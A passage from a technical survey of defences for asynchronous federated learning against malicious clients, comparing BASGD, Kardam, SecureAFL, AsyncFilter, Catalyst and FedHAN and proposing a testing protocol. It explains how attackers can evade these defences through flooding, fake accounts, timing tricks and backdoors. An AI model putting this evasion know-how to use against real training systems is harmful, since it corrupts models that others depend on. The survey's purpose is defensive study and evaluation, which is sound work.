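Dahan and Levy also ran tests on MNIST with nine clients, including a very fast malicious one, in which up to 40% of the updates were malicious. With one malicious client out of nine, the factor would be only 1.3 for an unweighted median, compared with 9 for a weighted one. However, they used this case to test trimming and momentum, not to compare weighted with unweighted rules. Trimming improved accuracy in various tests. The corrected momentum did about as well as ordinary momentum, and both generally beat plain gradients.

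The experiments also held $\beta$ at 0.25 instead of lowering it as $1/s_i$. At that setting, a client's estimate from ten updates earlier has a weight of only about 6% in its current estimate, so a client with 100 updates is hardly more accurate than one with 20. The results therefore support weighting by count in these conditions, but the theory may not explain why it helps. The gain may come partly from frequent clients having fresher vectors.

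### BASGD and one vote per buffer

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) deals with clients that send gradients more often by limiting how many of the aggregated values each client can affect. The method, BASGD, assigns each client to one of $B$ buffers on the server. Each buffer holds the running average of the gradients its clients have sent. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server takes a median, trimmed mean or other robust aggregate across the buffers, updates the model and empties them. The server returns the latest model as soon as a gradient arrives, so clients never wait.

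A client that floods the server with updates can fill only its own buffer. If $r$ clients are malicious, they can corrupt at most $r$ buffers, so $2r+1$ buffers are enough for a median. With two attackers among ten clients, five buffers of two clients each are enough, however many updates the attackers send. This method requires no trusted data.

The average inside a buffer has no protection, so a malicious client spoils the contributions of the honest clients that share its buffer, here up to two of the eight. More buffers reduce this loss but slow training, since the server must wait for the slowest buffer. If a set time passes without an update, the server empties all the buffers and redistributes the clients that are still responding.

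Yang and Li tested BASGD on CIFAR-10, with the images divided randomly among 30 clients. They used 10 buffers against 3 malicious clients and 15 against 6. When malicious clients multiplied their gradients by −10, BASGD trained reasonably well, while Kardam, an earlier filter that also works without trusted data, failed to converge. Adding momentum on the clients helped further, especially against attackers who know what the honest clients sent. On WikiText-2, BASGD with a trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam against such attackers, but the momentum version did better with every aggregator.

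Without any attack, accuracy fell as the number of buffers rose. The momentum version of BASGD was slightly slower than plain asynchronous training, taking 1,191 to 1,289 seconds for 160 passes over the data, depending on the aggregator, compared with 1,172 seconds. These times are for a fixed amount of training, so they don't measure how long each method takes to reach a given accuracy.

The experiments did not test flooding. Yang and Li report counts for one run, in which 10% of the clients were malicious and sent exactly 10% of the gradients.

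The guarantee is weaker than Dahan and Levy's, although it does not require a convex loss. Gradient noise, differences between clients' data and delay add error terms to the gradient bound that remain however long training continues. Very late honest clients also count towards $r$. With five buffers and a median, the proof covers two attackers, or one attacker and one very late honest client.

### Choosing what to count

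The right choice depends on whether the attacker finds it easier to add clients or to send updates faster. The table gives the attacker's share of the votes in the two cases above.

| What gets a vote | 2 fast attackers, 10 clients | 8 slow attackers, 17 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Each update | 56% | 30% |
| Each client's latest update | 20% | 47% |
| Each BASGD buffer | up to 40%, with 5 buffers | up to 47%, with 17 buffers |

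In the second case, BASGD needs as many buffers as clients, so the server has to wait for updates from all 17 clients before each step and loses most of the benefit of asynchronous training.

An attacker can usually send updates faster with almost no extra effort, while adding clients may require new devices or accounts. A server that weights clients by the number of updates they send should therefore cap that number. If the cap is twice the median, the two fast attackers' share of the weight falls from 56% to 33%.

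Otsuka and colleagues shrink repeated updates instead. In each round, a client's first update gets a weight of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of clients, and later ones get $1/q$, $1/q^2$ and so on. However many it sends, its total weight stays below

$$\frac1n+\frac1{q-1}$$

With ten clients and $q=21$, the limit is 0.15. The two fast attackers have a total weight of 0.30 and the eight honest clients have 0.80, so the attackers hold 27% of the total. A larger $q$ limits them more tightly but wastes more of fast honest clients' work. The round ends only when every client has reported, and the server then discards any computation still in progress. A client that never reports would keep the round open while everyone else's updates shrink towards zero, so the server would need a time limit.

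Limiting fast clients also helps with non-IID data. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) warns that relying on a few fast clients biases the model towards their data. This bias can be worse with a weighted median than with an average. In the FedStaleWeight experiment, the slow clients sent about 7% of the updates and held four of the ten classes. An average would give them 7% of the influence, but a median weighted by update count could ignore them almost completely wherever they disagreed with the fast majority.

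*Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* avoids the bias by having the server send the new model to a client picked at random from the whole pool whenever a client finishes, so fast clients get no more tasks than slow ones. This would also prevent flooding if the server accepted only one result per task, because two attackers among ten clients would receive about 20% of the tasks. However, training is slower because the selection doesn't favor fast clients.

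## Judging updates without trusted data

A server without clean data can compare an update with the same client's earlier updates or with other clients' updates. Both comparisons rely on knowing which client sent which update.

### Why client identity matters

| What the server compares | What it needs | How false identities defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The update with the client's earlier ones | A stored history for each client | A new account has no history |
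| The update with other clients' updates | An honest majority of separate clients | One attacker can open enough accounts to form the majority |
| The client's long-run record with a standard | Repeated judgements of the same client | A client with a bad record can start again under a new name |

A malicious client can also impersonate another client. Xie and colleagues point out that a synchronous server can discard updates with duplicate names, since it expects one update from each client per round. An asynchronous server expects repeat updates, so it can't identify impersonation from duplicate names alone. Giving each client a secret credential prevents impersonation, but it doesn't stop one attacker from registering many clients. If an attacker controls 10 of 50 clients, registering 31 more gives it 41 votes against the honest clients' 40.

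A reputation system weights each client's updates by the client's past record. Suppose the server scores each update 1 if it looks good and 0 if it looks bad, and sets the client's new reputation to 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the score. A client with a reputation of 1 that turns malicious falls to 0.48 after seven bad updates, even if the server spots every one. Together, those seven updates carry as much weight as 5.2 updates from a fully trusted client. If new accounts start at 0.5, the attacker now does better by registering again.

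Starting every client with a weight near zero would remove that incentive, but it would also leave honest newcomers and clients that seldom report with almost no influence. A compromise is to cap the combined weight of all new clients at, say, 5%, so opening more accounts only splits the same share.

### Kardam

In *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) introduced Kardam, which they believe was the first asynchronous method to tolerate Byzantine clients. It relies on smoothness: when the model moves a little, an honest gradient should change only a little. When client $p$ sends a gradient $g_p$, the server compares it with $g_q$, the gradient behind the previous model update, and accepts it if

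$$\frac{\lVert g_p-g_q\rVert}{\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert}\le Q_{(n-f)/n}\{\hat K_1,\dots,\hat K_n\}$$

Here $\hat K_i$ is the same kind of ratio for client $i$ alone, the change between its last two gradients divided by the distance between the models it computed them on. $Q$ is a quantile. With ten clients and up to $f=3$ attackers allowed for, the threshold is the seventh smallest of the ten ratios.

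Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and the gradient at $w$ is again $w-10$. The model has just moved from 6.0 to 6.5, and the previous gradient was −4.0.

| Update | Gradient | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and fresh | −3.5 | 1 | accepted |
| Honest, computed when the model was at 4 | −6.0 | 4 | rejected |
| Malicious, −10 times the fresh gradient | 35.0 | 78 | rejected |
| Malicious copy of the previous gradient | −4.0 | 0 | accepted |

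Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will reject some honest clients for being fast or slow. They also identify the best attack on it, which is to send gradients with tiny ratios that pass the filter but don't help the model. With three attackers among ten clients, this attack can make the filter reject three of the seven honest ones.

A frequency filter then stops a few clients from supplying most of the updates. The server checks the last $2f$ accepted gradents together with the new one, and rejects the new one if any $f$ clients supplied more than $f$ of these $2f+1$ gradients. With $f=3$, no three clients may supply more than three of the seven gradients, so all seven must come from different clients. If six of ten clients are fast, the server needs at least one update from a slow client in every seven, and it rejects the fast clients' extra updates while it waits. Damaskinos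 and colleagues leave open whether the rule is too strict for asynchronous training.

Kardam then multiplies each accepted gradient by a discount based on its staleness $\tau$. The discount can be any strictly decreasing function that starts at 1. In a simulation on CIFAR-100 with an average staleness of 12, training without a discount diverged. The exponential discount $e^{-0.2\tau}$ trained faster than $1/(1+\tau)$, although the two give similar weights at a staleness of 12 (0.09 and 0.08). At much greater staleness, the exponential discount became too small and $1/(1+\tau)$ trained faster.

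### Kardam's false rejections

A quantile threshold rejects some honest updates by design. With $f=3$ and ten honest clients, Kardam should in theory discard up to 30% of gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues measured 27.9% with the inverse discount and 19.6% with the exponential one. When three of the ten clients multiplied their gradients by −10, Kardam rejected every malicious gradient.

Xie and colleagues compared Kardam with Zeno++, their own method, which uses trusted data. They also found that Kardam rejected every malicious gradient, but it rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones too, and the resulting model was worse than one the server trained on its small trusted set alone.

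Xie and colleagues tested Kardam with four or eight malicious clients out of ten, although its proof assumes that fewer than a third are malicious. They also attribute Kardam's poor results to long runs of malicious updates, which their simulation allowed.

The frequency filter may explain much of the result. If the smoothness test rejects every malicious gradient, only honest clients can fill the rotation, which requires $2f+1$ clients. With eight malicious clients, only two are honest, too few even at $f=1$. With four malicious clients and $f=4$, the rotation requires nine clients, but only six are honest. Once each honest client has had a turn, the server rejects everything that follows.

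But too many attackers can't be the whole explanation. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* reports a test with only 3 malicious clients among 30, in which Kardam filtered out honest and malicious gradients at about the same rate. It did not converge at any value of $f$ tried. An operator needs to measure the false rejection rate under attack, because the rate in a trial with only honest clients can be much lower.

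### SecureAFL

SecureAFL, by Gao and colleagues, combines a similar smoothness filter with a median. To have something to take a median of, the server estimates what every absent client would have sent. When an update arrives from client $i$:

1. The server divides the change since that client's last update by the distance between the two models the client trained on.
2. It adds this ratio to a list of all past ratios and accepts the update if the ratio is no higher than the list's 80th percentile.
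3. It estimates a current update for each of the other $n-1$ clients.
4. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the estimates and the new update, or of the estimates alone if it rejected the update, and moves the model by the result.

Unlike Kardam, this filter compares a client only with itself, so being late doesn't count against an honest client. In the earlier example, a client that sent −6 at $w=4$ and then −4 at $w=6$ has a ratio of 1, no matter how long the second update took to arrive. But a client that always reverses its gradients sends 6 and then 4, which also gives a ratio of 1. A client that sends the same harmful vector every time has a ratio of 0.

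The percentile is also vulnerable because rejected updates stay on the list. If a quarter of all past ratios come from attackers and are very high, the 80th percentile is one of the attackers' ratios, and the filter lets the attackers through. The percentile should therefore be lower than the share of updates that come from honest clients. Gao and colleagues also tried the 40th and 60th percentiles on Fashion-MNIST, and the error under an adaptive attack rose only from 0.18 to 0.23.

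For the estimates, the server starts from the client's last update $g_k^{v}$, computed at model version $v$, and corrects it for the model's movement since:

$$\hat g_k^{t}=g_k^{v}+H_k\,(w^t-w^v)$$

$H_k$ is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Computing it exactly would take far too much computation, so the server approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses a few recent changes in the model and in the client's updates. With one parameter, $H_k$ is a slope. The honest client's gradient rose by 2 while the model moved by 2, so the slope is 1. If the model has since reached 9, the estimate is $-4+1\times3=-1$, which is exactly what the client would send.

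### What the estimates inherit

The client that reverses its gradients has a slope of −1, so its estimate at $w=9$ is $4-3=1$. This equals the update it would send, which points the wrong way. Gao and colleagues recognise that estimates for malicious clients remain malicious, and rely on the median to limit their effect. Their proof requires honest clients to outnumber malicious ones even when the server has rejected the newest update.

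The published algorithm also appears to keep rejected updates in a client's history. If so, an update that the filter excludes from one median can still affect the next, because the server can base the client's estimate on it. The server should build estimates only from accepted updates.

Every client gets one vote per step, even after it leaves. An attacker could register many accounts, send a few updates from each and disappear, and the server would keep estimating their contributions. Estimates should expire after a fixed number of versions.

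The estimates are rough even for honest clients. On Fashion-MNIST, the average error was 81% of the true update's length in rounds 200 to 300, and 59% from round 700 onwards. An error of 59% can put an estimate up to 36 degrees off the true update's direction. The convergence proof assumes only that this error stays bounded, so it allows for some error in the model however long training continues.

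Gao and colleagues removed one component at a time in tests where 10 of the 50 clients were malicious. The table gives the error rate on ordinary images, and the last column gives the attack success rate of a boosted backdoor.

| Version | Error, no attack | Error, adaptive attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Average instead of median | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
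| Filter without estimates | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Estimates and median without the filter | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Estimates only, ignoring new updates | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The filter alone is nearly useless against the adaptive attack, as expected given what it cannot detect. The fourth row is more surprising, because a median over 50 clients should withstand 10 attackers. Perhaps the honest estimates are so scattered that 10 attackers can shift the median much further than their number would suggest.

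Storage grows with the number of clients, the size of the model and the number of past changes kept per client. With three past changes per client, as in the experiments, the changes from 1,000 clients training a million-parameter model take about 12 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. In the experiments, the server used 0.456 gigabytes for a network of 140,000 parameters. The reported running time was 0.03 seconds with 50 clients and 0.06 with 300, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for undefended training.

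The estimates also let the server infer more about each client than it could from the updates alone. Gao and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation for stronger privacy, but secure aggregation hides the individual updates that both the filter and the estimates require.

### Comparing updates of mixed age

A server that can wait for several updates doesn't need to estimate any. It can also avoid mistaking old updates for malicious ones by comparing updates within age groups, as Sageflow does.

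Kang and Li (2024), in *AsyncFilter*, add such a comparison to buffered training. The server groups updates by staleness and keeps a moving average for each group. It then measures the distance $d_k$ from an update to the average of every group $k$, and computes a suspicion score from the distance to the update's own group:

$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{own}}}{\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}}$$

Suppose there are three groups. An honest update at distance 1 from its own group's average and 3 and 4 from the others scores 0.20. A malicious update far from all three averages, at distances 20, 21 and 22, scores 0.55. The server sorts the scores into three clusters. It discards the updates in the highest cluster, merges those in the lowest and holds the middle ones for a later merge, since they may come from honest clients with unusual data. If there is only one group, the formula as written gives every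 update a score of 1, so the server would need a different scale.

Kang and Li ran their tests with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, using strongly non-IID data and a buffer size of 40. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10. Each pair of figures shows final accuracy, first with undefended FedBuff and second with AsyncFilter.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, % | CINIC-10, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9, 84.8 | 56.0, 53.4 |
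| Gradient deviation | 70.3, 76.2 | 10.0, 49.2 |
| Little Is Enough | 52.0, 60.2 | 26.3, 53.2 |
| Min-Max | 84.7, 83.8 | 17.3, 56.8 |
| Min-Sum | 85.2, 85.6 | 51.3, 52.3 |

The gains on CINIC-10 are large. On CIFAR-10, Little Is Enough, an attack that adds small shifts to the average honest update, still lowers accuracy by about 25 points with the filter in place. Its updates get good distance scores because they stay close to the average.

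Under AsyncFilter, the server always discards the highest cluster, even when every client is honest, which may explain the loss of 2.6 points on CINIC-10 without an attack. It also updates the moving averages before it filters, so malicious updates influence what counts as normal. AsyncFilter needs no history for individual clients, but accounts that send many updates can pull an average towards their own updates.

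Catalyst, the defence in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, waits until $2f+1$ different clients have returned updates on the newest model version, where $f$ is the number of attackers it allows for. With 40 clients and $f=10$, it waits for 21 updates. The server clusters them by direction, keeps the largest cluster, shortens unusually long updates to the median length and averages the result. It accepts only one update per client for each version, so an attacker can't gain influence by sending many.

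When a late update arrives, the server clusters it with the earlier updates on the same version, provided that version is at most four behind. If the late update belongs with the majority, it contributes to the next merge. Its influence is small, however. If two of 40 clients are three versions late, the server scales their average change by $2/40\times1/3$, or one sixtieth, before applying the learning rate. Slow clients with rare data would barely affect the model. (The published formula subtracts this change, which would push the model backwards, so an implementer should check the sign.)

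With 10 of 40 clients multiplying their gradients by −10, Catalyst reached 68.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a fixed time, compared with 39.3% for BASGD. On MNIST, a backdoor succeeded on 0.5% of triggered images with Catalyst and 12.7% with Kardam. Without an attack, Catalyst reached 64.6% on CIFAR-10, but for that run the server set $f$ to zero and waited for only two updates instead of 21. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much preparing for attackers reduces performance when there are none. Client times were also fairly similar, with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, so few updates can have been very late.

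Clustering can also fail when client data is non-IID. If 11 honest updates split into groups of six and five, ten identical malicious updates form the largest cluster. The server can require the largest cluster to contain more than half of the updates, but it then has to skip the merge whenever the honest updates differ too much to form a majority.

### Learning the weights

All these methods use rules that the designer chose in advance. A simple version of the alternative proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* is to minimise

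$$\sum_i \alpha_i f_i(w),\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

over both the model $w$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, where $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The server alternates between improving the model with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the model fixed.

Without a further limit, the second step gives all the weight to the client with the lowest loss. If no client may hold more than 0.4 of the total weight and the losses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0, the weights become 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The client with a loss of 2.0 may be malicious or may be the only one with rare data. If clients report their own losses, a malicious client can claim a low one.

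Delay makes losses harder to compare, which is why Sageflow compares them only among updates of the same age. Even if learned weights work well on simultaneous updates, an asynchronous server would therefore have to group losses by model version or re-estimate them before using such weights.

### Recovering after detection

Detection usually takes several rounds, and removing a malicious client doesn't undo what it has already done to the model. *FedHAN*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues, adds a recovery stage to buffered training. Clients may train reduced versions of the model, so the server caches each client's latest update and fills in missing parameters from earlier updates.

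The weight of each part of an update depends on its age. A newly received part with staleness $\tau$ gets weight $\beta^\tau$, where $\beta$ is below 1, and the weight of a cached part is multiplied by $\beta$ each round. With $\beta=0.8$, a newly received part that is two versions old gets 0.64, while a cached part that had 0.50 falls to 0.40. The server multiplies the weight of filled-in parts by a further constant. It can also reuse cached updates from clients that did not report, if those updates point in nearly the same direction as the current merge.

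In FedHAN, the server measures the distance between each client's update and the global update from the same starting version. If the distances form separate groups or contain outliers, the server splits them into two groups and removes the clients with the larger distances. Otherwise, it treats no client as malicious, which AsyncFilter cannot do.

After a detection, the server returns to the model from $m$ rounds earlier and repeats those rounds without the removed clients. The remaining clients compute exact updates for the first few rounds and at regular intervals after that. For the other rounds, the server estimates their updates from stored history, using the same Hessian approximation as SecureAFL. If $m=50$ and clients compute exact updates for the first five rounds and every ninth round after that, each client does ten rounds of extra work instead of 50. With a million parameters,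 100 clients and 20 updates per round, the cache and the history take up about 5.6 gigabytes.

Wang and colleagues report that their method improves on leading methods by 7.86% in model accuracy, 12% in detection accuracy and 7.26% in accuracy after recovery (7.16% in their introduction). These figures don't show how many honest clients the server removed by mistake. Such errors matter more here because the server also excludes removed clients from the rounds it repeats.

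Recovery also depends on catching every attacker and on choosing an early enough starting point. If the server finds only four of five malicious clients, it treats the fifth as honest and includes it in the repeated rounds. If the attack began 80 rounds ago and the server goes back only 50, it restarts from a model that is already poisoned.

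## Testing a defence before relying on it

Recovering from an attack takes extra training and may leave some of the damage in place, so an operator should test a defence for weaknesses before deploying it. Published results can't replace this testing, because each comes from one arrangement of clients, delays and attacks, and a defence that does well in one can fail in another.

### Five tests in order

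Each test adds one difficulty to the previous test, so the tester can tell what caused a failure. All five tests should use the same model and clients, and the tester should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results.

1. Train with no attack and no delays, once with the defence and once with plain averaging.
2. Add realistic delays, still with only honest clients.
3. Add simple attacks, such as label flipping, sign flipping and random noise.
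4. Add backdoors, both boosted and at normal length.
5. Add an attacker who knows the defence and its settings.

The first test measures how much accuracy the model loses by using the defence when nobody attacks. The loss can be large. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST, the error without an attack was 0.12 for undefended training and 0.22 for AFLGuard.

The best source of delays for the second test is a log of when each client's updates reached the server. If the tester draws delays at random instead, every client is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, so the test can't show what happens to the data of a client that is always slow.

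Backdoors need a separate test because they may leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues tested undefended training on Tiny-ImageNet, a large set of small photographs. The error was 0.61 without an attack and 0.62 with a boosted backdoor, even though the backdoor worked on every triggered image.

In the last test, the attacker should control when its updates arrive as well as what they contain. The tester can take each weight in the merging rule and simulate the client that gains most from it. An age discount favours a client that answers at once, and a rule that counts updates favours one that reports ten times as often as the others. Sageflow favours a client that waits until it will be alone in its age group, and a reputation system favours one that behaves well for months before it attacks.

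### Four measurements

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | Share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong | Backdoors, and harm to small groups |
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer | Triggers that the tester did not try |
| False rejection rate | Rejected honest updates divided by all honest updates | Honest updates that the server accepts at almost no weight |
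| Accuracy on rare data | Accuracy on held-out examples from clients with unusual data | Groups that the tester did not identify |

When measuring the attack success rate, the tester should leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. The tester should also measure the rate on an unattacked model, because it too puts some triggered images in that class by mistake.

A defence can seriously harm a small group with little effect on clean error. If clients with rare data supply 5% of the test examples and a defence cuts accuracy on those examples from 85% to 25%, that alone lowers overall accuracy by only 3 points.

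According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), existing detection methods often mistake many benign clients for malicious ones. The tester should measure this false rejection rate both with and without an attack, since Kardam's results differed so much between the two. The rate should also be measured separately for slow clients and clients with rare data. Small groups need long runs, because even if the server rejects none of 20 updates from a group, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

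A median or a weighted average doesn't reject anything, so it has no false rejection rate. The tester can instead train a second model without the group's clients. If both models are equally accurate on the group's data, the first model learned nothing from those clients.

### SecureAFL against earlier defences

Gao and colleagues compared SecureAFL, their own method, with five earlier defences and with undefended asynchronous training. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and updates up to ten versions old. Methods that need trusted data received 100 clean examples. The attackers saw every client's updates, knew which defence the server used and attacked throughout training. The table gives the error on ordinary images without an attack and under an adaptive attack, followed by the success rate of a boosted backdoor.

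| Method | Fashion-MNIST: no attack, adaptive | Fashion-MNIST: backdoor | CIFAR-10: no attack, adaptive | CIFAR-10: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.12, 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.22, 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Kardam | 0.17, 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.25, 0.87 | 0.42 |
| BASGD | 0.14, 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.29, 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Sageflow | 0.14, 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.28, 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Zeno++ | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23, 0.32 | 0.54 |
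| AFLGuard | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25, 0.37 | 0.26 |
| SecureAFL | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.23, 0.35 | 0.03 |

Kardam, BASGD and Sageflow all had an error of 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST under the adaptive attack, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. None had an error above 0.18 under label flipping or sign flipping. Random noise, also part of the third test, would have revealed the weakness of BASGD, with an error of 0.73, and Sageflow, with 0.90. But Kardam's error under noise was only 0.15, so an operator who stopped at the third test would have approved it.

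SecureAFL is clearly best on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Zeno++ has the lower error under the adaptive attack, 0.32 against 0.35, but each figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.03, so the difference may be due to chance. The backdoor attack, however, succeeded on 54% of triggered images with Zeno++ and on only 3% with SecureAFL.

A fifth dataset, Udacity, comes from self-driving cars, and the model predicts a number instead of a class. On this dataset, Zeno++ had an infinite error under three of the four attacks, while undefended training always had a finite error. A defence that works for classification can therefore be worse than no defence on another kind of task.

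### What the comparison leaves open

People usually know how to set up their own method well, and rankings can change depending on who runs the test. When Fang and colleagues tested their own AFLGuard on CIFAR-10, it did much better than Zeno++ under an adaptive attack. In the newer comparison, Zeno++ has the lower error, 0.32 against AFLGuard's 0.37. The two tests used different attacks, and the earlier one used a simplified Zeno++.

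Park and colleagues designed Sageflow to merge groups of updates, but Gao and colleagues class it among the methods that handle one update at a time. In that form its loss weights have no effect, which leaves mainly the entropy filter to stop an attacker. Sageflow's result is therefore weak evidence of how well the original design works.

In each round, the simulation also picks one of the 50 clients at random and gives it a randomly chosen recent version of the model to simulate delays. Ten malicious clients therefore send about 20% of the updates, and none can flood the server. SecureAFL might cope with flooding because it gives each client one vote, but the experiments don't test this.

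No client is consistently slow in this simulation either, so no kind of data always arrives late. The reported results cover test error and attack success, but not false rejections or accuracy on rare data. If honest ratios stay in the same range throughout training, SecureAFL's 80th-percentile filter would reject about a fifth of honest updates when nobody attacks. An operator would have to measure whether those rejections fall mostly on clients with unusual data.

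Further tests on Fashion-MNIST varied one condition at a time. As the longest delay increased from 5 versions to 50, Kardam's error under random noise rose steeply beyond 20 versions, while SecureAFL's stayed low. When the clients' data became very uneven, Zeno++ and AFLGuard failed even against fairly simple attacks. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the trusted examples and the clients' data. The trusted examples were a random sample of all clients' data combined, so they matched the population but could still differ greatly from any single client's data.

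*Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in data and devices undermine checks on how similar models are and on how consistent a client is over time. Its method compares the internal features that each client's model computes, using a reference model trained on public data. The paper reports that this cuts average error under attack to 0.42 times that of other methods. An operator also needs the absolute error to judge whether the model is usable, because the same ratio would mean an error of 0.38 if the other methods' error were 0.90, but 0.13 if theirs were 0.30.

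### Attacks that hide among late updates

Buffered training gives the server several updates to compare, but their different ages make the comparison less reliable. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested an attack whose updates stay within the normal range for loss, entropy and distance. The test used 60 clients, 20% of them malicious. Honest clients took between one and six time units to train locally, and the server merged updates once per unit. The attacker did not see honest clients' data or models.

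Two of the eight defences, FLARE and LFR, have not been described yet. FLARE compares the models' second-to-last layers, and LFR checks performance on trusted data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each of the eight defences lost. In the second results column, the attacker knew which type of defence the server used.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST, even split | Same, defence known | Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, even split |
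|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 58.8 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 56.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2 | 79.5 | 22.3 | 31.5 |
| Length cap | 12.7 | 69.3 | 78.5 | 15.4 |
| FLARE | 22.9 | 50.3 | 29.4 | 21.6 |
| AFLGuard | 17.6 | 38.4 | 20.2 | 14.1 |
| LFR | 47.8 | 79.5 | 51.2 | 30.1 |
| Entropy filter alone | 48.4 | 79.6 | 77.9 | 35.6 |
| Sageflow | 28.2 | 79.4 | 60.9 | 17.2 |

Across the datasets, including one of traffic signs, accuracy fell by 8.2 to 78.5 points when the attacker did not know the defence. When the attacker knew the defence, Sageflow's accuracy on evenly split Fashion-MNIST fell from 89.4% to about 10%, no better than guessing. In the same setting, label flipping had reduced Sageflow's accuracy by 0.9 points and sign flipping by 0.2.

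Simple attacks can do more harm than elaborate ones. Against FLARE on CIFAR-10, plain label flipping caused a loss of 44.6 points, about twice the loss from the new attack. This is a reason to keep simple attacks in the test even when a more elaborate one is available.

Mixed staleness helps the attacker because the server has to tolerate honest updates that look odd. Suppose honest updates from the newest version lie within a distance of 1 from their centre, and those from six versions ago lie up to 5 away. A filter that keeps the late clients must accept distances up to 5, so a malicious update at a distance of 4 passes. The same update would stand out in a synchronous round, where every update starts from the same version. Pang and colleagues found that the damage grew as they raised the maximum staleness from 3 to 9.

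If this explanation is right, comparing distances only among updates of the same age should remove much of the cover. AsyncFilter and Catalyst make such comparisons, but they were not among the eight defences. Sageflow also groups updates by age, but compares their losses rather than their distances.

The malicious clients also reported at every merge, like the fastest honest clients. If the 48 honest clients were spread evenly over the six training times, about 20 of them reported per merge, so the 12 malicious clients sent about 38% of the updates. With weights inversely proportional to staleness, the malicious clients' share of the total weight would be about 50%, because their updates were always fresh.

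In the tests of older attacks, the malicious clients reported at their own varied speeds, which would give them a share of the updates closer to 20%. The newer attack therefore had both a better disguise and more frequent updates, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Pang and colleagues suggest that the server could merge only a random selection of the updates from each age, but they expect this to reduce accuracy when there is no attack. A cap on each client's share of the updates may reduce accuracy less.

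### How many clients an attacker controls

Most of these experiments make at least a tenth of the clients malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this share is far too high for an app on millions of phones. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million devices to have 25% of the clients. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device.

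Compromising 0.01% of an app's billion installations still means controlling 100,000 devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that each phone an attacker buys would cost about $25, or $2.5 million in total, not counting the cost of avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. They point out that someone with that much access could make money more directly, for instance by stealing login details. An insider at the app's developer could reach a much larger share of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no merging rule would help.

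They then measured the damage at these levels in synchronous training with plain averaging. The table gives percentage accuracy on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), CIFAR-10 and shopping records (Purchase).

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

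Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, and the data poisoning figures support them. But a loss of 9 or 10 points to model poisoning seems large for an attacker who controls one client in 10,000. With at most 50 clients chosen at random per round, a malicious one would take part in only about one round in 200.

Their case for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of clients malicious, robust methods lost less than 1% of accuracy in most settings, and a simple limit on the length of updates protected the model as well as rules that need more computation. Limiting how many examples each client may contribute was also effective against data poisoning.

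Later work has not settled what fraction of malicious clients to test. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2025) reports an attack that breaks eight recent defences, and concludes that federated learning is considerably less robust than people had thought. That result concerns how strong attacks are, not how hard it is to control clients. *XFED* (2026) uses a more realistic 10,000 clients, with the server sampling 1% per round, but still makes 1% to 30% of all clients malicious. Even 1% is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for model poisoning, and puts an average of one malicious client in each round.

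Shejwalkar and colleagues report the percentage of clients that are malicious, which can badly understate the attacker's share of the updates on an asynchronous server. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and each sends 100 updates for every one from an honest client, they supply about 9% of the updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts on a large scale. A low fraction is therefore realistic only if the server checks that clients are real devices and limits how often each one reports.

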